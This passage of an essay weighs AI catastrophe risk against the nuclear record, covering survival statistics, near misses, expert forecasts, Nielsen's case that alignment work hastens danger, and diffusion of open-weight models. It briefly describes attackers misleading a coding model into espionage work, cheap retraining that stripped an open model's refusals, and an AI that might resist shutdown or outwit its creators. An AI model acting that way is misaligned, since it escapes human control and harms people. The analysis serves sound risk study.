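Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could persuade other physicists to stay quiet only by telling them why, which would spread the secret further. Even if he went to President Roosevelt, and Roosevelt managed to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would find it independently, and before long any inventive science student could too.

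The government could try to control the materials instead. After the first few cities were destroyed, people might accept a ban on glass and batteries, though old pieces of glass would remain for decades. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with ruined cities, constant surveillance and summary executions for anyone who keeps the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, societies fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

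This leads to what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

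The reasoning depends on the number of people who could use the weapon:

expected attackers = people able to make the weapon × share of them who would use it

If 100 million people could make an easy nuke and only one in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 100 attackers. If fissile material limited the weapon to nine governments, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the expected number of attackers would be about 0.00001. Governments have different motives from individuals, so the second figure is not an estimate of the risk of nuclear war. But the comparison shows how Argument B can hold even if few people are malicious, provided the weapon is easy enough to make.

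Some people are willing to cause mass destruction. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists. Its leaders came to believe they should help bring about the end of the world. Among other schemes, they bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. They never came close to building a nuclear bomb, but they made sarin, a nerve gas, and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. No group outside a government is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon.

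In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is generally making mass destruction easier for small groups, and he warns against relying too heavily on stronger government. His doubt is reasonable, since one invented example can't establish a trend. The thought experiment is more useful for testing explanations of the nuclear record, because it changes only the material and leaves people's motives and governments much as they were. Treaties and sanctions that could restrain a few dozen governments would have had little effect on millions of individuals.

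The bottleneck is already less of an obstacle for governments. Miller cites work by the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, who found that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build its own centrifuges, the machines that now enrich most uranium, and easily hide them. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. If Kemp is right, whether governments hold back now depends more on whether they want a bomb and what they would lose by building one.

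The bottleneck was also a matter of luck, because uranium-235 is naturally scarce and no treaty or safety policy made it so. For AI, the supply of advanced computer chips is usually cited as a similar limit.

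## What eight decades without nuclear war show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. Optimists about AI often argue that people have lived with their most dangerous technology for 81 years, that the experts who expected it to destroy them were wrong, and that the experts who now expect the same of AI are therefore probably exaggerating.

The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, recalls a 1946 warning from Einstein's committee of atomic scientists that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". They haven't, and Miron would bet that AI won't either. He argues that predictions of catastrophe consistently overestimate the harm from new technologies, but most of his examples are of people underestimating a technology. Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, Clifford Stoll called the internet overhyped, Paul Krugman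 compared its economic impact to the fax machine's, and Steve Ballmer gave the iPhone no chance of a large market share. These examples are better evidence that AI will matter a great deal than that it will be harmless.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

The political scientist John Mueller makes a stronger version of the argument. In the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, he lists the disasters people have expected since 1945, including surprise attacks, accidental wars and nuclear terrorism, and points out that none has happened. "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated," he writes.

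Some of the forecasters were eminent. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with humanity extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under a single world government. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker says Mueller has collected more than seventy false predictions, with deadlines spread over several decades. He accepts that nobody can refute a single forecast that gave only a probability, but he thinks so many false predictions suggest that forecasters are biased towards scaring people.

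Mueller also cites the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow, who in 1960 called it a "certainty" that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. Snow's prediction, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, was conditional. Unless governments accepted some risk and agreed to limit nuclear weapons, starting with a ban on tests, the arms race would speed up, more countries would join it, and some of the bombs would go off. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but they kept testing underground and the arms race continued. Snow's condition was therefore partly met, so he was wrong, but less clearly than the usual quotation implies.

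Snow reasoned that if enough countries made enough weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. That could still prove right over a long enough period, but he was wrong about the rate. For an explosion to be 99% likely within ten years, the yearly chance would have to be about 37%.

Mueller went looking for failed predictions, so his collection can't show what share of forecasters failed. Some warnings also help prevent what they describe, as Kennedy's warning about the spread of the bomb may have done. But a moderate form of Pinker's point is still reasonable. Many well-informed people gave nuclear war far too high a probability, and people who warn about AI may be making the same mistake. In *Doomsday Not Coming*, Pinker adds that false alarms can themselves be disastrous, citing the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified partly by the fear of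 an Iraqi bomb.

### What 81 years can rule out

If the chance of nuclear war is p every year, then:

chance of 81 years without nuclear war = (1 − p)⁸¹

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 33% |
| 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 2% | 19% | 81% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 95% |
| 37% | practically zero | practically certain |

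If the yearly chance of nuclear war were above about 3.6%, the world would have had less than a 5% chance of avoiding one for this long. By the usual statistical standard, that rules out higher values, including Snow's forecast. But if the yearly chance were 1%, the world would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war, and one would be more likely than not in the next 81 years. Mueller's choice between extraordinary luck and overstated risks leaves out the possibility that the risk is serious and the world has been only moderately lucky.

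The record favours lower estimates. Someone who in 1945 thought a yearly chance of nuclear war of 0.1% was as plausible as 1% should now consider the lower figure about twice as plausible.

The formula also assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is false. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. One crisis with a one-in-three chance of war, and no risk in any other year, gives the same 67% chance of avoiding war over eight decades as a steady risk of 0.5% a year.

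A record of survival can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone. After 81 years, about 195 would still have inhabitants, and historians on each could report a perfect record. Some philosophers conclude that such a record is no evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody could have observed anything else. Others reply that people are more likely to be alive on a safe planet than on a dangerous one, so survival is some evidence of safety. This problem hardly affects the evidence about smaller disasters. A nuclear war that killed ten million people would have left billions to record it, so the absence of such wars is ordinary evidence about how likely they are.

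### How close the crises came

Near misses could narrow the range, because there have been several and none led to nuclear war. But historians disagree about how close most of them came.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy was trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface with practice depth charges, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree. Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, told a conference in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

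The men on board gave more complicated accounts. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer, recalled that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo while the submarine was underwater, then calmed down after consulting Arkhipov and another officer. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described a dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, shining searchlights and firing their guns. The National Security Archive takes the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* goes further and says that Savitsky panicked and came close to launching it. The danger was real, but the evidence that Arkhipov's veto prevented a nuclear war is weak.

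Historians know more about the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Records at the National Security Archive indicate that officers took eight minutes to conclude there was no attack. A computer test had produced the warning. The following June, a faulty chip caused two more alarms within four days. During the second, some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

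The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect further false alerts but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. The record mostly supports him, since officers could check the screens against radars and satellites that showed no missiles. The alarm on 9 November happened in mid-morning, which makes the best-known story about it doubtful. In that story, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m., and the all-clear came just before he would have called the president.

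On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought the United States would not start a war with only five, and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nielsen's claim that Petrov and Arkhipov each stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange is stronger than the evidence allows. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and Russian officials have since said that Soviet leaders would have wanted confirmation from other sources, including radar.

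But his superiors were unusually nervous. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had told his officers that their main objective was not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike, and by 1983 he led the country. That November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) confirm that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use exercises as cover for a first strike.

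American analysts disagreed about how serious the 1983 war scare was. A 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a 1990 review by the president's intelligence advisers concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles has since argued that there was no war scare over Able Archer.

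The submarine incident, the three false alarms at NORAD, Petrov's alarm and Able Archer make six episodes. If each had a 1-in-50 chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 11%. If each had a 1-in-5 chance, it was about 74%. The near misses are therefore a reason to take the risk seriously, but they don't establish how large it is.

### What specialists estimate

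Decision-makers have to act on some estimate, even a rough one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes a description of the Cuban missile crisis in which the hawks wanted the option most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted to keep the risk of nuclear war as low as possible, even if that was less likely to get the missiles out.

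In the largest survey of nuclear specialists, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a median estimate of 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. A sample of the American public had a median of 10%.

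The table adds some earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues list. The yearly figures spread each forecast evenly over its period.

| Forecasters | Event | Median | Per year | Chance of 81 quiet years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% | 58% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% | 16% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the population by a tenth by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% | 91% |
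| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 4% | 0.05% | 96% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% | 82% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Same | 1% | 0.05% | 96% |

The questions differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But the yearly figures vary more than fortyfold, and the record since 1945 doesn't rule out any of them.

People who gave low estimates in the 2024 survey often pointed to the absence of nuclear war since 1945, so their forecasts don't independently support an argument based on the same record. They also cited mutual assured destruction, rational leaders and better safety mechanisms. People who gave higher estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the weakening of arms control.

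The median expert thought six policies together would halve the risk. One was a secure network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to talk in a crisis. The experts gave this network only a 15% chance of going ahead within three years. If they are right about its benefits, governments are managing nuclear weapons less well than the optimistic argument assumes.

### Whether nuclear war could kill everyone

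Many AI warnings are about extinction, and it's unclear whether nuclear weapons have ever threatened that. The most likely route would be nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, temperatures drop and crops fail. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Others doubt that so much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. In 2018, a Los Alamos team modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found much less cooling than earlier studies had.

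Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive. Extinction would require more, such as a permanent failure of farming everywhere. In 1950 Szilard proposed a bomb that would spread radioactive cobalt and calculated that a small number of these bombs could make the world uninhabitable. As far as anyone knows, no country has built one, and Nielsen doubts that they would be as destructive as Szilard expected.

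*What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had separate questions about catastrophe and extinction. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. They thought AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe on that scale (about 2%) but more likely to cause extinction (about 0.38%). A long period without nuclear war is therefore weak evidence about extinction from AI, because most nuclear wars would not have caused extinction.

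### What kept the peace

The usual explanation is deterrence, in which a government doesn't attack because it expects devastating retaliation. This works only if the victim can identify the attacker and still strike back, and if the attacker has something to lose.

Mueller thinks deterrence had little to do with the long peace. He argues that the Second World War had already taught leaders not to fight another, and he quotes the American diplomat George Kennan, who never believed that the Soviet Union would have overrun Western Europe if there had been no nuclear weapons to deter it. If Mueller is right, the peace is a poor example of people managing a dangerous technology, because nobody wanted to start a world war anyway. But fear can start a war that neither side wants, and his explanation doesn't fully account for 1983, when Soviet leaders worried about an attack that NATO wasn't planning.

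Deterrence also can't explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against enemies that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a "nuclear taboo", a shared sense that using the weapons would be wrong. Nielsen credits arms treaties and the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany was not building a bomb, helped found the conferences. Luck probably helped too, particularly aboard the submarine B-59.

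Deterrence applies to AI mainly when a government might use it as a weapon. A government that launched an AI-designed cyberattack or pathogen would risk retaliation against its cities and economy, although its victims might struggle to prove who was responsible. Deterrence is much weaker against a doomsday cult like Aum Shinrikyo, and a taboo wouldn't have stopped its leaders.

If people lost control of an AI system, their opponent would be the system itself. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, nuclear security is essentially about controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its creators. Such a system might want to avoid being shut down, so people could in principle threaten it with shutdown. But the threat would work only if the system believed they could carry it out, and people who had already lost control of it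 might not be able to.

Treaties could still help, because they restrain the people who build AI and don't require the AI to fear anything. But governments would need a way to check compliance. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. The essay predicts that no equivalent signal will reveal the first superintelligence. It also warns that AI in nuclear command systems could act faster than people can judge. Such speed would weaken the human safeguards that Brown relied on.

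### How much to revise an estimate for AI

The nuclear record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain that AI will cause a catastrophe within a decade or two, since distinguished people were once just as confident about nuclear war. It also justifies moderately discounting the estimates of alarmed experts. In the 2024 nuclear survey, the median expert's estimate was five times the median superforecaster's. Miron cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within thirty years. If Hinton's estimate were too high by the same factor, the chance would be 2–4%.

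Even that discount could be too large. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. People who are good at forecasting politics may underestimate a technology that changes this quickly.

The factors that kept the nuclear peace justify further lowering an estimate of AI risk only for some kinds of misuse, mostly by governments that fear retaliation. They give little reason to lower an estimate for loss of control. Pinker dismisses annihilation by AI because of how he thinks designers will build and test such systems, not because of the nuclear record. In the same essay, he calls nuclear war a real threat that is "nowhere near being solved".

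AI's own record is too short to put a tight limit on its yearly risk. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the 5% standard, four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly chances above about 53%. The systems have also changed greatly, so the absence of a catastrophe with early chatbots is weak evidence about the risk from autonomous agents.

Someone who estimates the risk at 2% could reasonably take Miron's side of the bet and still want governments to spend heavily on prevention, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

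## Whether AI capabilities can be turned to harm once they exist

Argument B would apply even to an AI system that never disobeyed, because it is about what the system can do and who gives the orders. Nielsen has made this argument in three essays written between 2023 and 2026. He also thinks that much of the work people do to keep AI under control is bringing the danger closer.

### Nielsen's argument about control

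Nielsen holds that a deep understanding of the world is always dual-use. Quantum mechanics made modern materials, molecular biology and computer chips possible, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A biologist who learns how to make a treatment less harmful has usually also learned what would make it more harmful. Nielsen expects superintelligence to produce far more such knowledge, much faster, and to put it within reach of small groups.

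In a footnote to his 2026 essay, Nielsen admits that the nuclear case doesn't quite fit his account of biology, in which he imagines a dial that researchers can turn towards good or harm. A bomb depends on a chain reaction that either sustains itself or doesn't, so there was no dial to turn. He relies instead on a broader claim, that basic understanding comes before all of its uses, good and bad. He says logic can't settle whether that understanding leads to more good than harm, because the answer depends on how the world happens to be.

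In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. If bombs "just went off at random", nobody would build them, and there would be no nuclear threat. Similarly, he thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Microsoft's Tay, AI would still get only a few lines on an inside page of the newspapers. Paul Christiano and other researchers concerned about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. That success drew money and talent into the race to build more powerful systems.

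Finally, he argues that safeguards are less durable than the capabilities they restrain. Once people know how to build an aligned superintelligence, others can use the same ideas to build one with different limits or none, and armies, intelligence agencies and criminals will want to. The limits are also less stable because people disagree about what an AI should refuse to do and keep changing their minds, whereas understanding the world is a clear goal. Alignment may therefore speed up the development of dangerous capabilities without removing them.

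In 2023 Nielsen called this a dilemma and said he was torn. By 2025 his view had hardened, and he wrote that he believed many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. He added that he had never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

The history of warheads supports Nielsen only in part. A bomb that exploded at random would have been useless, and coded locks made weapons at foreign bases more acceptable. But the military also flew bombs with unreliable safety switches around the clock. It insisted that a weapon work when ordered and was much less strict about other kinds of control. A technology probably needs a minimum of control before anyone will use it widely. Beyond that minimum, better control may do little to speed up its spread. In that case, alignment work on a product that already sells would do less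 harm than Nielsen fears.

### Whether hastening a danger makes it larger

In a postscript to the 2025 essay, Nielsen responds to a common complaint that he must want uncontrolled superintelligences. He says he doesn't, and compares alignment to arm strength for a swimmer hoping to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms are probably necessary, but a swimmer who trained nothing else would end up slower. He accuses his critics of confusing control over a superintelligence with safety from it.

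That is a fair distinction, but it leaves open whether alignment work raises or lowers the total risk. Let L be the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control, and M the chance of one from misuse if control holds:

total risk = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − M)

The table covers a hypothetical case in which alignment research halves L but also raises M by hastening dangerous capabilities. The last column gives the value of M at which the research would stop being worthwhile.

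| L without the research | L with it | M without the research | Total without it | M at which the total is no better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 28% | 20% |
| 2% | 1% | 10% | 11.8% | 10.9% |

In the first row, the research would have to double the risk of misuse to do net harm. In the second, raising that risk by less than one percentage point would be enough. Nielsen's conclusion should therefore appeal most to people who think loss of control is unlikely. Nielsen himself finds loss of control plausible, which makes his conclusion harder to reach.

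Hastening a danger doesn't necessarily increase it. If a capability arrives in 2030 instead of 2033 and nobody would have used the three years to prepare, people face the same danger earlier. The risk grows only if they would have spent the time building defences. Nielsen thinks they would need that time because defences often depend on institutions, which change much more slowly than technology. That's reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how much sooner alignment work would bring dangerous capabilities, or how much safer the world would have become in that time. Alignment work that hastens these capabilities raises total risk only if the lost preparation adds more risk than the work removes by making loss of control less likely.

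Nielsen makes a narrower argument about what an individual researcher should do. He argues that companies will always pay for alignment because it helps them sell AI, so he advises people to work on governance and defences, which the market neglects. This is good advice if he is right about the companies, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim about extinction. If a company would quickly replace a researcher who left, the researcher's work did little either to make AI safer or to speed it up.

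Byrnes raised a different objection, that if a single superintelligence ends up dominating the world, its alignment will matter more than anything else. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only one part of keeping people safe, and that companies will supply plenty of it anyway. He suspects that alignment work has made such an outcome less likely but brought it closer in time, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

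Developers might align a superintelligence to refuse to create any technology that human institutions couldn't handle. People have sometimes seen such dangers coming. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone discovered fission. In 2024 a group of biologists publicly abandoned their line of research after concluding that it could lead to organisms that immune systems couldn't defend against. A superintelligence might see further ahead. But the rule would have to bind every superintelligence anyone built, and it seems to Nielsen that enforcing it would require surveillance of everybody.

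### How people have misused AI so far

Nielsen writes mostly about AI systems that don't exist yet. The evidence on existing systems largely concerns hacking and biology, and much of it comes from the companies that sell those systems.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming assistant, for espionage. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers misled the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that the model then did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few.

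This is a plain case of weaponisation, since Anthropic built the tool to help programmers. But the account is Anthropic's own, and outside security specialists complained that it contained too little technical detail to check. The model also made things up, including passwords that didn't work. The hackers were government-backed professionals, so the episode shows that AI can save skilled attackers a lot of labour, but not that it can turn amateurs into skilled attackers.

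OpenAI rates its models by how much they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. "High" means roughly that a model removes the existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, and "Critical" that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model, as a precaution. On 1 September it gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

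Those are a developer's judgements of its own products, but the UK AI Security Institute runs separate tests on "ranges", simulated networks that can be attacked safely. One range represents a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-protected company.

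A success rate of 30% would be hopeless for customer service, but an attacker can keep trying:

chance of at least one success in ten attempts = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The slow improvement in AI agents' reliability offers less protection against misuse than it might seem to, because a hacker may need only one success, unlike a hospital that needs its software to work every time. On real networks, however, a failed attack can alert the defenders, which makes repeated attempts riskier.

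The evidence from biology is more reassuring, but older. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience took part in a randomised trial. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the main set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

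Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate or cutting it sharply. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but that could also be chance. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make difficult laboratory work easy for beginners. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

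Anthropic's assessment of a newer model is more worrying. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, because a well-funded team has the laboratory skills that the beginners lacked. The assessment relies on the judgement of a company that wants to sell the model, although a company concerned only with sales would be unlikely to have disclosed the potential uplift.

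The first premise of Argument B, that somebody can turn a destructive capability into a weapon, therefore holds up well for hacking. A model that finds flaws in software can also attack that software, without anyone needing a factory to build a weapon. Biology is closer to the nuclear case, because acting on the knowledge still takes materials, equipment and practice. No known misuse of AI has come close to causing a catastrophe. The premise that AI will become destructive enough to cause one (B4) remains a forecast, but the developers' own assessments make it harder to dismiss than it was in 2023.

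### Uranium runs out and models don't

The need for fissile material slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because each bomb requires its own supply. A country that gives some of its material away has less left, and exploding a bomb uses up the material in it. A trained AI model can be shared without the owner losing it and run repeatedly without being used up.

| | Fissile material | Trained AI model |
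|---|---|---|
| First supply | Needs expensive factories | Needs an expensive training run |
| Second supply | Nearly as hard to make as the first | A copy of a file |
| After use | Gone | Unchanged |
| Inspection | Inspectors can weigh and seal it | Nobody can count the copies |
| Giving it up | Owners can hand it over or dilute it | Owners can't prove they kept no copy |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it requires several specialised chips, and running thousands of agents at once requires many more. The number of chips an attacker can get therefore limits the scale of an attack. But people can rent chips by the hour, and the owner of a data centre can't easily tell what a customer is using them for.

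Nielsen pointed out in 2023 that the cost of reaching a given level of capability also keeps falling. Building GPT-3 had taken a large team and a lot of money only a few years earlier, but by then small open-source groups were getting better results on modest budgets. Uranium enrichment also became cheaper, but that took decades.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody has to steal or rebuild it. The best open-weight models are still behind the leading closed ones. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then among the best open-weight models. Index points don't translate directly into months, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In May 2026 the US government's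 Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind.

If the eight-month lag also applied to hacking, an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview's April performance by about December 2026. This is only an illustration, since the lag may well differ between skills. But it suggests that a company that withholds a dangerous model gives the rest of the world months of extra time, whereas the scarcity of fissile material has given it decades.

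When Anthropic caught the hackers in 2025, it closed their accounts and warned the organisations they had attacked. The developer of an open-weight model could have done neither, because it can't see who is using a copy or for what. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues did this to an open model for a few hundred dollars. The retrained model was far more helpful with dangerous biological questions than the original. The experiment didn't compare it with a search engine, so it is better evidence that safeguards are easy to remove than that the model gave help users couldn't have found by searching.

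Some developers try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data of Evo 2, a genome model that it released openly. The model performs very badly when people ask it for such viruses, but the institute warned that further training might get around the measure, and Nielsen is nearly certain that it would. Some evidence suggests that omission can be more robust. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that language models trained without certain dangerous biology resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on it, far more than earlier safeguards had. The models could still use the missing information if somebody supplied it with the question.

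### A weapon or a factory

Many people object to the nuclear analogy because AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology. In 2026 this objection became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When negotiations failed in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. The government had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

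In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that allowing Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, applied the comparison to Anthropic itself a few weeks later in *Anthropic and Alignment*. He argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company. He concluded that if AI is going to be that powerful, Anthropic has to accept a subordinate position, or the government will either destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson didn't want Anthropic destroyed, and he acknowledged that current models are nowhere near rivalling the military, but he thought no state would tolerate an independent power that could.

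In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he thinks the analogy is wrong and compares AI to industrialisation, which transformed every part of the economy. By Thompson's logic, nineteenth-century governments could have seized any factory and ruined any manufacturer who refused an order. Patel also points out that the Pentagon could have bought AI from one of Anthropic's competitors, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement. Patel says that if only one company could ever build such systems, he would agree that it shouldn't be a private company.

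In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Derek Thompson (2026) asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, why private companies should be allowed to build AI for profit if it is like a nuclear weapon, which American law doesn't let them build. Clark replied that AI resembles a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that the task is to decide which products may leave it. As an example, he said that Anthropic had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, to test what its models understood about nuclear technology and keep dangerous knowledge from spreading.

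Patel and Clark make a strong case against treating an AI company like a private maker of nuclear weapons. Regulators can ban private nuclear weapons outright because nobody needs one for a peaceful purpose, but a ban on capable AI would also take away the uses that most people want and give officials enormous power. Anthropic has suggested that rules for the most advanced AI may need to resemble those for nuclear energy or finance. Patel worries that a government could stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" to punish a model that criticised its tariffs or refused to help it spy on people.

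Neither Clark nor Patel denies that AI could become extremely destructive. The factory in Clark's analogy produces nuclear weapons, and the industrial revolution, Patel's comparison, led to chemical weapons, aerial bombing and eventually the atomic bomb. Patel takes seriously the prospect of superhuman hackers and biological weapons researchers, and he proposes banning specific harmful uses of AI, as governments did with the worst products of industry. A general-purpose technology can have catastrophic uses even if most of its uses are harmless. Its generality makes the dangerous uses harder for regulators to isolate, but it doesn't make them less dangerous.

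Bans on specific uses also have a weakness that follows from Patel's own forecast. He expects that within about a year of any advance, many others will be able to train equally good models, which is why he thinks no company will hold a dangerous monopoly. If he is right, a dangerous capability would also soon reach people who ignore bans. Launching a cyberattack is already a crime, but the law deters foreign intelligence services and doomsday cults less than it deters people who fear prison.

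Patel uses surveillance to show how quickly cost can stop being a barrier. The United States has about 100 million security cameras. He assumes that an AI model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, that each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the small units of data that models process), and that a million tokens cost 10 cents. This would cost roughly $30 billion a year. If the price of a given capability keeps falling tenfold every year, as he expects, the annual cost will be about $300 million two years later and $3 million two years after that. A police state isn't a catastrophe in the sense of many millions of deaths, but the same fall in price would apply to other harmful uses that are currently too expensive.

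### Who holds the switch

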